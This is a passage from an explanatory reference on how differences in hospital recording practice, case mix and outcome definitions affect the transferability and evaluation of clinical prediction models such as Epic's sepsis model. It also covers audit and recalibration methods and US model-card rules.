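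A model's success at one hospital is weak evidence that it will work well at another. The Covid-19 model that Van Calster and colleagues discuss had an average AUROC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients. In a new group, the researchers expect an AUROC from 0.63 to 0.87 and a ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) from 0.23 to 1.89.

### Moving a mortality model between American hospitals

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used eICU records of 70,126 intensive care stays at 179 hospitals. They built a simple model to predict death in hospital from 14 items in the SAPS II score. They trained it separately at each of the ten hospitals with the most stays and tested each version at the other nine, using 1,631 stays from every hospital. They then grouped all the hospitals into four regions, trained a model in each region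 and tested it in the others, using 5,000 stays per region.

The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of results in brackets. The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are as spread out as they should be. It is below 1 when the model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones.

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC in the new place | 0.801 (0.778 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
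| Change in AUROC after the move | −0.018 (−0.065 to +0.032) | −0.001 (−0.017 to +0.016) |
| Calibration slope in the new place | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.98) | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.02) |

Moving a model to another hospital typically lowered its AUROC only slightly, and more than a quarter of the moves raised it. But some hospitals' models lost substantially more, including the one from the hospital with the most stays, which lost a median of 0.087.

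Part of this probably comes from the model itself. In the middle half of hospitals, between 3.9% and 9.3% of patients died, so 1,631 stays would include roughly 64 to 152 deaths, which is few for a model with 14 predictors. Singh and colleagues note that a slope near 0.8 usually indicates overfitting. The regional models used three times as many stays and included data from many hospitals with different practices. Either difference could explain why they performed better at other hospitals, although Pike's results suggest that the variety of data matters more than the amount.

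Singh and colleagues then looked for the reasons and found that the mix of patients and measurements differed significantly between every pair of hospitals. An algorithm that searches for likely causal links connected the hospital directly to age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six blood tests. Differences in the remaining items seemed to follow from these. A hospital's region, size and teaching status explained some but not all of the variation. The size of the overall difference between two hospitals' data poorly predicted how much AUROC a model would lose.

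The study cannot separate the effect of recording practice from other differences between hospitals. A direct link between hospital and blood pressure could reflect sicker patients, different treatment or more frequent readings, and the database has no independent measure of any patient's condition. Recording habits could also affect the model, because it used the worst value in 24 hours, the lowest coma score, and averages in place of missing results.

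### Nine hospitals with the same sepsis model

In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), Patrick Lyons and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022 at nine hospitals in one network. They later gave the figures for each hospital to Patel, Crusco and colleagues for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

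| Hospital | Encounters | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. However, the link with the sepsis rate depends heavily on hospitals A and B. The rank correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is −0.67 across all nine hospitals but −0.33 without those two.

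Case mix is a sensible explanation. The AUROC does not depend directly on how common a disease is, but hospitals with a lot of sepsis also tend to have many other very ill patients whose vital signs and blood results look septic. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care rather than sepsis, shows a similar pattern. In Patel and colleagues' results from seven Yale New Haven hospitals, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 and was generally lower where a larger share of patients went to intensive care, with a rank correlation of −0.89. Nobody has to diagnose or code a death or a transfer, so undercoding cannot explain that pattern, although hospitals do differ in how readily they transfer patients.

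For sepsis, however, recording practice would also link low sepsis rates to high AUROCs, because a hospital that labels only its sickest patients has both a low recorded rate and an inflated AUROC. The nine-hospital study can't separate this effect from a real difference in illness, because its sepsis rates come from the same records as its labels.

Patel and colleagues pooled these results with two studies from Michigan and got an AUROC of 0.65 for the first version, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, well below the range that Epic had reported. The pooled figure is less broad than it looks, because Lyons's hospitals supplied 87% of the 922,754 encounters and the two Michigan studies, which cover overlapping periods at the same medical centre, probably include many of the same patients. For the second Michigan study, Patel and colleagues used the AUROC for the period before patients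 met the sepsis criteria, one of several that the Michigan researchers had calculated.

All five Epic tools pooled in the meta-analysis varied between sites far more than chance would produce, with I², the standard measure of this, at least 93%. With hundreds of thousands of patients, even modest differences between sites will push I² towards 100%, so the range across sites is more informative. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies concerned first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients.

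### The second version of Epic's model

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested that newer model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria at every site and counted each patient's scores up to the moment the patient met those criteria. MetroHealth is a single hospital in Cleveland that serves many poor and uninsured patients, and Emory's figures combine six academic and community hospitals in Georgia. Michigan and Oregon each contributed one large academic hospital.

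| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Median length of stay, patients without sepsis | 17 hours | 24 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
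| Score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are correct at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The length of stay suggests that case mix explains much of the spread. Half of the non-septic patients at Emory and MetroHealth went home within about five hours. Many of them probably came to the emergency department with minor problems, and a model can easily rank them below a patient with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found that case mix made a large difference even within one health system using one definition. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the same model had an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. By triage category, it ranged from 0.74 among the most urgent patients to 0.95 among less urgent ones, though only 30 of the less urgent patients had sepsis.

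Recording practice also affected which patients were in the four-system test. Epic considers scores from the first hour unreliable without a complete blood count and advises hospitals to ignore them. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. A hospital with a slow laboratory loses more of its early cases, which are usually easier to detect. The exclusion removed nearly a third of sepsis cases at Michigan. It cannot explain the whole ranking, since MetroHealth lost a fifth of its cases and still had the highest AUROC.

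The four health systems tested different versions of the model. Each had adjusted it to its own past patients, so each version could adapt to local recording habits as well as local illness. This may be why a score of 14 at Michigan identified as large a share of sepsis cases as a score of 37 at Emory. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for this adjustment.

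Wong, Currey and colleagues also ran the first version on the same patients with the same labels, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across hospitals. That range of 0.19 fell to 0.10 with the new model, so a good part of the old gap between hospitals came from the model. It is not clear whether the local adjustment or the better design narrowed the gap, because Epic changed both at once and the study has no results for the new model without adjustment. The new model's alarms were also live during the test, so they may have prompted some of the blood cultures and antibiotics that define a sepsis case, although sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years.

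Two other 2026 results show how much the AUROC depends on the evaluator's choices. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every score separately. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, but 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order. The same cut-off lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.02 in the four-system test. The two teams may have differed in how they handled patients who never had a lactate test. Dutta and colleagues' average precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 when they applied the cut-off, which suggests that a larger share of the remaining patients had sepsis.

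### A model that travelled well

Duke University in North Carolina trained a model called Sepsis Watch on its records from October 2014 to December 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports the model's results on 205,005 visits to the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, similar to the 0.88 and 0.94 in tests at Duke. Their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives more detail for each site.

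| | Akron City | Barberton | Green | Wadsworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached to a hospital | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Visits | 121,131 | 48,244 | 22,893 | 12,737 |
| AUROC | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.928 |
| Sepsis cases caught when 20% of alarms are correct | 76% | 71% | 27% | 61% |

This result shows that a model can perform well away from where it was developed. The test took place in a different state, several years later and during the pandemic, and the team reports no adjustment to local data. But the last row of the table varies more between departments than the AUROC does. The department with the highest AUROC caught the smallest share of its sepsis cases when the alarm threshold was set so that one alarm in five was correct.

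The test was also easier than usual in several ways. Valan and colleagues kept Duke's definition of sepsis, which combines signs of inflammation, an order for blood cultures and evidence of organ damage. Vital signs and blood results make up most of that definition and are also the model's main inputs. Epic's model likewise got its highest AUROC under SEP-1, a definition of the same type. All the patients came through emergency departments, where sepsis is easier to predict than on wards. The four departments belong to one organisation and probably share many recording habits, so their similar results are weak evidence that such habits don't matter. The team included the model's developers at Duke and staff of Cohere Med, a company in California.

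### A benchmark for case mix

An evaluator can estimate how much of a drop in AUROC comes from case mix by calculating the model-based concordance, which is the AUROC the model would have at the new hospital if its predicted risks were exactly right. This calculation uses only the predicted risks of the patients there, not whether they died.

If patient i has a risk of pᵢ and patient j a risk of pⱼ, the chance that i dies and j survives is pᵢ(1 − pⱼ). The model ranks that pair correctly if pᵢ is the higher risk. Adding up all pairs, in both directions, gives

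benchmark = [sum of pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) over pairs where pᵢ > pⱼ] ÷ [sum of pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) over all pairs]

with tied pairs counting half in the top sum. The five invented patients at hospital A, from the start of this reference, had risks of 80%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 10%. For the patients at 80% and 40%, the chance that the first dies and the second survives is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Over all ten pairs, the correctly ranked outcomes add up to 4.25 and the wrongly ranked ones to 0.85. The benchmark is 4.25 ÷ 5.10, or 0.83, the same as the AUROC calculated from the patients' actual outcomes.

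Suppose a model had an AUROC of 0.80 at its development site, and a new hospital has a benchmark of 0.74 and an observed AUROC of 0.70. The drop from 0.80 to 0.74 occurs because the new hospital's patients have more similar risks, which makes them harder to rank. The further drop to 0.70 means that the predicted risks are wrong for some patients.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models of heart and vascular disease. The models' median AUROC was 0.76 in the developers' data and 0.64 in data from clinical trials, which tend to recruit similar people. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so the trial patients' greater similarity to one another accounted for about a third of the drop.

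The benchmark treats the recorded predictors as true, so when a recording habit makes patients look more alike, it wrongly counts the effect as case mix. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, half of whom would have a high result on a blood test. The risk of death is 25% with a high result and 5% with a normal one, so 150 patients die at each hospital. The first hospital tests everyone. The second tests only the patients on certain wards, who make up half its patients and are no sicker than the rest. An analyst assigns the untested patients an average result, which gives them a predicted risk of 15%.

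| | Tests everyone | Tests half |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 150 | 150 |
| Observed deaths | 150 | 150 |
| Observed AUROC | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Benchmark | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The patients at the two hospitals are identical, and the whole gap in the model's scores comes from differences in testing habits. An analyst would still conclude that the second hospital's patients are more alike and that the model works as well as anyone could expect.

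Other recording habits are mistaken for faults in the model. At hospital B in the first section, where staff entered the lowest coma score for sedated patients, the benchmark is 0.82, almost the same as at A, but the observed AUROC is 0.67. The analyst would blame the model for the difference. Wrong outcome codes can have the same effect because they lower the observed AUROC but not the benchmark, which does not use outcomes.

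### Models that read notes

A model can pick up more local habits from clinical notes than from a table of blood results, because doctors write to a template, copy earlier text forward and use their department's abbreviations. For example, a model might learn that a mention of a family meeting predicts death in intensive care. At a hospital where staff record these meetings on a separate form, the notes of dying patients won't mention them, and the model will underestimate those patients' risk.

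The closest recent evidence concerns search rather than prediction. Many hospital tools retrieve relevant notes from the record and pass them to a language model, which writes an answer. In *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Mikkelsen (2026) compared ten retrieval models on finding a particular document among 500, in three collections: dictated medical reports, published case reports and fictional notes written by a language model. Mikkelsen also varied the wording of the search and how the software split the documents, then calculated how much of the variation in retrieval scores each factor explained.

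| Factor | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.8% |
| Collection of documents | 24.6% |
| Search by keywords or in full sentences | 19.2% |
| All effects of context (collection and type of search) | 49.0% |
| All effects that involve the model | 47.6% |

In Mikkelsen's comparison, the ranking of the models changed between document collections, more so with keyword searches than with full sentences. Mikkelsen also cites a study of two Mayo Clinic sites, which found that notes differed considerably between record systems and that this affected how well language software transferred. Mikkelsen concludes that context matters as much as the choice of model and that hospitals should test such tools on their own documents.

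The result is weaker evidence about hospitals than the headline comparison suggests. Without the type of search, which has nothing to do with documentation, the collection of documents explains 24.6% of the variation, compared with 40.8% for the model. None of the three collections represents a hospital, and the invented notes were unusually uniform. Mikkelsen also took the search terms from the target documents, which makes the task easier than a real search. The study shows that the style of documents can change which model does best, but not how much two hospitals' notes differ in style.

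### Changing the record but not the patients

To isolate the effect of recording practice, researchers have to change the record while the patients stay the same. The studies of 179 hospitals, nine hospitals and four health systems could not do this, and neither could the test of Sepsis Watch, because patients and recording habits both change from one hospital to the next. Two studies from earlier sections came closer. Liu and colleagues followed health systems that suddenly changed how they charted coma scores, and Pike deleted readings from patients' records to imitate a hospital that measures less.

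Comparisons of outcome definitions, such as those by Dutta and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues, isolate the effect of the labelling rule. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the choice of definition changed AUROC by 0.09, about the same as the gap between the four health systems in the test by Wong, Currey and colleagues. But comparisons of definitions do not show what happens when hospitals with different documentation habits apply the same rule.

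Lasko and colleagues describe an experiment that isolated the effect of a scanner on a model's errors. The model reads retinal scans to decide which patients need a specialist, and it made errors in 5.5% of cases on its original type of scanner and 46% on another. Its developers had built it in two parts, one that maps the layers of tissue in a scan and one that recognises disease from the map. When they retrained only the first part on the new scanner, the error rate fell to 3%, so the second part had not caused the errors. Researchers can rarely do this with hospital records, because nobody knows the patient's true condition well enough to train the first part on it.

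A study of hip X-rays cited by Van Calster and colleagues comes closest to separating the effects of patient characteristics from those of hospital processes. A model that detects fractures had an AUROC of 0.78 on 5,970 images. When the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight for height, recent falls and pain, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the type of scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. By that reckoning, patient characteristics accounted for 0.11 of the 0.28 by which the model beat chance, hospital processes for 0.15, and the image of the bone for almost nothing. These shares are imprecise because doctors request urgent X-rays for people they believe to be badly hurt, so some of what the researchers counted as process is information about the injury.

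## Detecting and reducing documentation effects

Few hospitals can match patients as closely as the hip X-ray study did, but an evaluator can still look for documentation bias in existing records by grouping hospitals, re-scoring patients, re-reading charts or watching for sudden changes.

### Grouping hospitals by a recording habit

This check needs only a database that covers many hospitals. The evaluator picks a measure of documentation habits, such as the share of patients with a coma score of 3 or the number of codes per admission, and calculates it for each hospital. She then groups the hospitals by that measure and compares the model's AUROC, false positive rate, calibration and O/E ratio across the groups.

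Van Schaik and colleagues did this with coma scores, but their result was hard to interpret because units with many truly comatose patients also enter many 3s. It would help to repeat the comparison in patients who were never sedated, since the habit of entering a 3 for sedated patients cannot affect them. If the false positive rate differs between groups only among sedated patients, charting is a likely cause. If it differs just as much among patients who were never sedated, the units probably admit different kinds of patients. The model-based concordance can also help estimate the effect of case mix, although its estimate includes the effects of some recording habits.

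The same method works for equipment and departments. In *Benchmarking bias*, Heming, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) report that the sensitivity and specificity of a chest X-ray model differed by 23% between two types of X-ray machine. They also describe four models that missed more abnormal X-rays but raised fewer false alarms in emergency patients, and did the opposite in inpatients and intensive care patients. A general shift in the scores would produce that pattern, and a different threshold for each department might correct much of it.

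### Re-scoring patients under another hospital's rule

An analyst can apply one hospital's recording rule to another hospital's records and rerun the same model. The patients and deaths stay the same, so any change in the results comes from the rule. For example, the invented hospital's O/E ratio was 1.21 with coma scores of 15 and 0.68 with scores of 3.

Small changes in severity scores can substantially change the ratio of observed to expected (O/E) deaths. *Mortality predicted by APACHE II* (1996) starts from an O/E ratio of 1.13 and shifts every patient's score by the same amount. Adding two points lowered the ratio to 1.00, and adding four lowered it to 0.89. Removing two raised it to 1.27, and removing four raised it to 1.44. A recording habit that adds two points to the average patient's score could therefore hide a 13% excess of deaths, but the calculation does not show that any hospital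 has such a habit.

Re-scoring usually works only from a more detailed record to a less detailed one. An analyst can delete readings to imitate a hospital that charts hourly, or replace a pre-sedation coma score of 13 with a 3, but cannot recover the 13 from a chart that contains only the 3. A registry can avoid this problem by storing both scores, as the British audit of critical care does. *Case mix, outcomes and comparison of risk prediction models* lists the pre-sedation score and the score from the first 24 hours as separate items.

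The analyst also has to decide whether to retrain the model. *The record is part of the task* (2026), which deals with software that classifies maintenance, safety and recall reports, uses the same procedure to retrain a model on each version of the record and measures the difference in performance. Retraining shows whether one version contains less useful information. But a hospital about to buy a finished model needs to know how that model will perform on its records, so in that case the analyst should leave the model unchanged.

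### Reading a sample of charts again

A second reading can find errors that a database check would miss:

1. Draw a random sample of the hospital's charts.
2. Ask trained staff from outside the unit to extract the predictors from the original notes, without seeing the first entries or knowing who died.
3. Run the model on both versions and add up the expected deaths in each.
4. Divide the second total by the first, and multiply the hospital's expected deaths by the result.

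In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 stays, 90 deaths and 100 expected deaths, so its O/E ratio is 0.90. Auditors re-read 200 charts, and the expected deaths in those charts fall from 20 to 16. The correction factor is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8, which reduces the hospital's expected deaths to 80. The corrected ratio is 90 ÷ 80 = 1.125, so a hospital that seemed to have 10% fewer deaths than expected now seems to have 12.5% more.

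Another sample of 200 charts would give a slightly different factor. The uncertainty depends on how much the predicted risk changes from chart to chart. If s is the standard deviation of those changes and n is the number of charts, the 95% range for the fall in expected deaths is roughly

4 ± 1.96 × s × √n

The table shows two ways in which expected deaths could fall by 4. In both, the predicted risk of death for each affected chart changes by 20 percentage points.

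| | Errors in one direction | Errors in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Charts with a lower risk on second reading | 20 | 50 |
| Charts with a higher risk on second reading | 0 | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the changes (s) | 0.06 | 0.125 |
| Correction factor (95% range) | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.88) | 0.80 (0.63 to 0.97) |
| Corrected O/E ratio (95% range) | 1.125 (1.02 to 1.26) | 1.125 (0.92 to 1.44) |

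In both cases the audit suggests that the original ratio was too low. When there are errors in both directions, the audit can't show whether the hospital has more deaths than expected. Real audits tend to find errors in both directions. Polderman, Girbes and colleagues (2001), in *Accuracy and reliability of APACHE II scoring in two intensive care units*, re-read 186 randomly chosen charts, and the APACHE II score fell in 51%, rose in 26% and stayed the same in 23%.

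Halving the width of the ranges would take four times as many charts. Reviewers could get the same precision with fewer by drawing extra charts from patients whose entries are most doubtful, such as sedated patients, and then weighting them back to their true share. The ranges also leave out chance variation in the number of deaths, which is about 20% in either direction for 90 deaths.

In *Impact of operator expertise on collection of the APACHE II score* (Ledoux, 2005), junior clinical staff and research coordinators each scored the same 465 intensive care patients, and senior staff re-scored a fifth of the records.

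| | Junior staff | Research coordinators | Senior staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 14.7% | 21.6% | 20.8% |
| O/E ratio (95% range) | 1.22 (0.96 to 1.52) | 0.87 (0.70 to 1.06) | 0.76 (0.40 to 1.3) |

The AUROC was above 0.8 whoever did the scoring, so it did not reveal the difference between scorers. The range for senior staff is very wide because their ratio uses only the deaths among about 93 re-read patients, probably around 15. Using the second reading only to correct expected deaths makes better use of the data, because the ratio can then include all 465 patients. If the re-read patients were typical, the correction factor is 20.8 ÷ 14.7, or 1.41, and the ratio for all patients falls from 1.22 to 0.86, almost the same as the coordinators' figure.

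Averages over many units can hide such differences, because errors that cancel out across units may still distort the ratio of any one of them. In *Interobserver variability in data collection of the APACHE II score*, Chen, Martin and colleagues (1999) had 342 records from nine intensive care units read a second time. Average predicted mortality was 30% in one reading and 27% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. But agreement on the coma score was poor, with a kappa of 0.315 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

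A regulator should not audit only the hospitals with suspicious ratios. If charts at the average hospital also overstate risk by 10%, correcting only one hospital's charts makes that hospital look worse than it is.

### Watching for sudden changes

A hospital can also plot its recorded variables and average predicted risk each month and compare them with deaths. Suppose the invented hospital with 300 sedated patients switches from entering 15 to entering 3. Its average predicted risk jumps from 6.6% to 11.7% in the first month. If its patients had really become that much sicker, annual deaths would rise from 80 to about 142.

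A real increase in risk would add about five deaths a month to the hospital's usual seven, or about 60 a year. Chance alone could make two annual totals of about 80 differ by 25, so a year without a rise in deaths would suggest a change in charting, but a single month has too few deaths to tell. Death counts also can't confirm a small shift, because a charting habit that raises predicted risk by 5% corresponds to only four deaths a year. The hospital would instead have to look for a change in the variable itself and compare its date with changes to forms, software or training.

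This method detects only changes in documentation habits, so it will miss a hospital that has entered 3 for every sedated patient since it opened, because that hospital's chart will be flat.

### Changing what staff record

The most direct remedy is to write down rules for recording data and teach them. In the Netherlands, each intensive care unit that joins the national registry sends at least two doctors to a training session of about five hours, and they then train their colleagues. Arts, Bosman and colleagues (2003), in *Training in data definitions improves quality of intensive care data*, asked doctors to extract data from the same three records before and after the session. The share of accurate items rose from 79% to 86%, and accuracy on the coma score rose from 73% to 85%. A control group that repeated the task without training did not improve.

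After training, the typical error in a patient's predicted risk of death fell from 17 to 9 percentage points with SAPS II but hardly changed with APACHE II, which most of the doctors already knew. 14% of items were still wrong or missing, but the records contained deliberate traps, and the error rate in the registry itself was about 6%. Polderman, Jorna and Girbes (2001), in *Inter-observer variability in APACHE II scoring*, found that strict rules and training raised agreement between doctors from 59.7% to 76.5%, but 10–15% variability remained even among experienced specialists.

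Neither study measured whether hospitals' death ratios became more comparable. Training makes colleagues more consistent, but if each hospital teaches its own rule, training may replace scattered errors with errors shared by a hospital's staff. All hospitals therefore need to use the same rule. Changing the rule also makes scores from before and after the change no longer comparable.

With an explicit "not assessable" entry, nurses don't have to choose between a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 3 and 15 for a sedated patient, though the readers in St. Louis often disagreed about when to use the entry. Also storing the last score from before sedation would give the model more information about the patient.

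The developers of the Philips model recommend automated capture, which removes copying errors and saves staff time. But a nurse still has to judge the coma score, and a hospital that automates before its neighbours will appear to improve because it records more extreme values. Analysts can keep only one reading an hour before scoring, which makes hospitals comparable again but discards information.

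### Changing what the analyst uses

Laboratory-based outcome labels removed most of the coding gap between the Toronto and Stanford children's hospitals. However, they still depend on how much a hospital tests, and many conditions have no defining test. Trained reviewers can read charts instead, as they do in an American surgical quality programme that covers more than 450 hospitals. The reviewers, usually nurses, look for complications after selected operations, and a surgeon checks each complication they find. Their labels are more consistent, but chart review is expensive.

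Kiser, Eilbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability*, used these labels to test whether grouping detailed codes into broader categories helps a model work at other hospitals. They trained models on 5,775 operations at University of Utah Health and tested them on 15,434 at Intermountain Healthcare. The models detected infections from the diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests recorded in the 30 days after surgery.

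Of the 9,559 detailed items in the Utah data, 44.8% never appeared at Intermountain. For urinary tract infections, ten diagnosis codes appeared only at Utah, five only at Intermountain and eleven at both. A standard vocabulary groups all 26 codes under one heading. When the detailed items were grouped this way, every category in the Utah data also appeared at Intermountain. The table gives each model's AUROC.

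| Infection | Detailed codes: Utah | Detailed codes: Intermountain | Grouped codes: Utah | Grouped codes: Intermountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical site infection | 0.906 | 0.763 | 0.904 | 0.833 |
| Pneumonia | 0.953 | 0.683 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
| Sepsis | 0.964 | 0.890 | 0.948 | 0.883 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.936 | 0.929 |

Grouping the detailed codes shrank the average drop in performance between the two health systems from 0.12 to 0.04. About three-quarters of the improvement came from pneumonia. Utah had only 44 pneumonia cases, and 30% of its data went to testing, so the detailed pneumonia model may simply have overfitted. Most of the pneumonia improvement also appeared when the researchers kept the detailed codes but dropped those that the two systems did not share. For sepsis, the drop shrank only because the grouped model was less accurate at Utah, and performance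 at Intermountain did not improve.

The evidence for surgical site infection is more convincing because Utah had 291 cases and grouping helped about twice as much as dropping the unshared codes. Most of the gain came from grouping the drugs or the diagnoses, and grouping the laboratory tests added little. A vocabulary can correct for hospitals choosing different codes, but it cannot restore a diagnosis that nobody coded.

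Grouping did not make the models' alarms usable either. Kiser and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught. The detailed sepsis model scored 0.47 at Utah and 0.05 at Intermountain, the same score as flagging every patient there. The grouped model scored 0.09. Both models ranked patients well but needed a new alarm threshold.

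Training on data from many hospitals is another way to make a model less dependent on local habits. Pike found that measurement patterns helped at new hospitals only when the training data came from many hospitals. Lasko and colleagues warn that adding a new hospital's data to the training set can restore performance there but leave the model near chance at a third. A powerful model can also infer which hospital a patient came from and use that to predict. Developers should therefore test on hospitals left out of training. Removing information that varies between hospitals, for example by ignoring measurement indicators when the model is moved to a new hospital, usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Lasko and colleagues think the loss could be severe, because so much clinical data varies between hospitals.

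### Why local recalibration helps one comparison and spoils the other

Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted risks to local results without retraining it. Markgraf et al (2001) used logistic regression to customise APACHE's predictions. In its simplest form the equation is

ln(new odds of death) = a + b × ln(old odds of death)

and the analyst chooses a and b to fit the hospital's own patients. If b is positive, every patient keeps the same rank, so the AUROC does not change. Recalibration therefore corrects a habit that shifts all the risks, but it does not repair the ranking when a habit moves some patients above others.

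This adjustment is usually good for bedside use. If a model gives patients an 8% risk of death and 10% of them die, their doctors need the 10% figure, whether the gap comes from missing codes, sicker patients or poor care. However, the hospital needs enough recent deaths to estimate a and b, and has to repeat the work when its recording changes. For outcomes such as sepsis, it also needs accurate labels, because the adjustment reproduces any undercoding in them.

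The same adjustment ruins a comparison of hospitals. Fitting a in a logistic regression forces the predicted deaths to add up to the observed ones, so each hospital's O/E ratio becomes exactly 1 in the data that the analyst used. In this invented example, two hospitals each have 1,000 stays:

| | Records too few illnesses | Has avoidable deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths expected with average care and full records | 100 | 80 |
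| Deaths the model expects | 80 | 80 |
| Observed deaths | 100 | 100 |
| O/E ratio before recalibration | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| O/E ratio after local recalibration | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| O/E ratio with full records | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Recalibration gives the right answer for the hospital with poor records but hides 20 avoidable deaths at the other. The model can't distinguish the two hospitals because both have 80 expected and 100 observed deaths, but a second reading of their charts could.

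A body that compares hospitals can instead refit one formula to all of them together, as analysts do every year for the English HSMR. This keeps the average ratio at 1 and preserves both real differences between hospitals and those caused by documentation. The body has to correct the records to remove the differences caused by documentation. A locally recalibrated model can still be useful to the hospital itself, because its O/E ratio in later years shows whether deaths have changed since the adjustment.

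### What rules and guidance ask for

A hospital that buys a model needs to know how the training data were recorded, but vendors have often published little about this. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021) describes a review of the documentation for 12 of Epic's models. The documentation met barely 40% of 220 recommendations from published guidelines, and only a third of the models had been tested outside their training setting.

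According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), American regulators have since January 2025 required vendors of certified record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, covering its purpose, training data, validation, performance, known risks and maintenance. A vendor could describe its training data in these terms without explaining how staff scored sedated patients.

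The "model card" requirements are ending. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, to remove the model card requirements entirely. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it still removes the model card requirements. The rule's stated aim is to reduce burden and increase flexibility for developers and providers (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, and some amendments follow on 1 January 2027.

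Guidance for hospitals has moved towards more testing. The Joint Commission (2025), which sets standards for American health care organisations, announced a partnership with the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI. ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* reports that the partners' guidance of September 2025 covers local validation and monitoring. According to the summary in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), it advises hospitals to ask vendors for model cards and data on bias, test tools on local data and audit regularly for bias. In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*.

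The federal programme no longer requires model cards, so hospitals will have to ask for them, probably through their purchasing contracts. Heming and colleagues propose that the cards also report performance by imaging device and data source. For models that use patient records, a hospital could ask which coma score the training hospitals entered for sedated patients, whether staff or monitors charted the vital signs, and how the vendor defined the outcome and its onset. It could then re-score its own records under the vendor's rules before judging the model.
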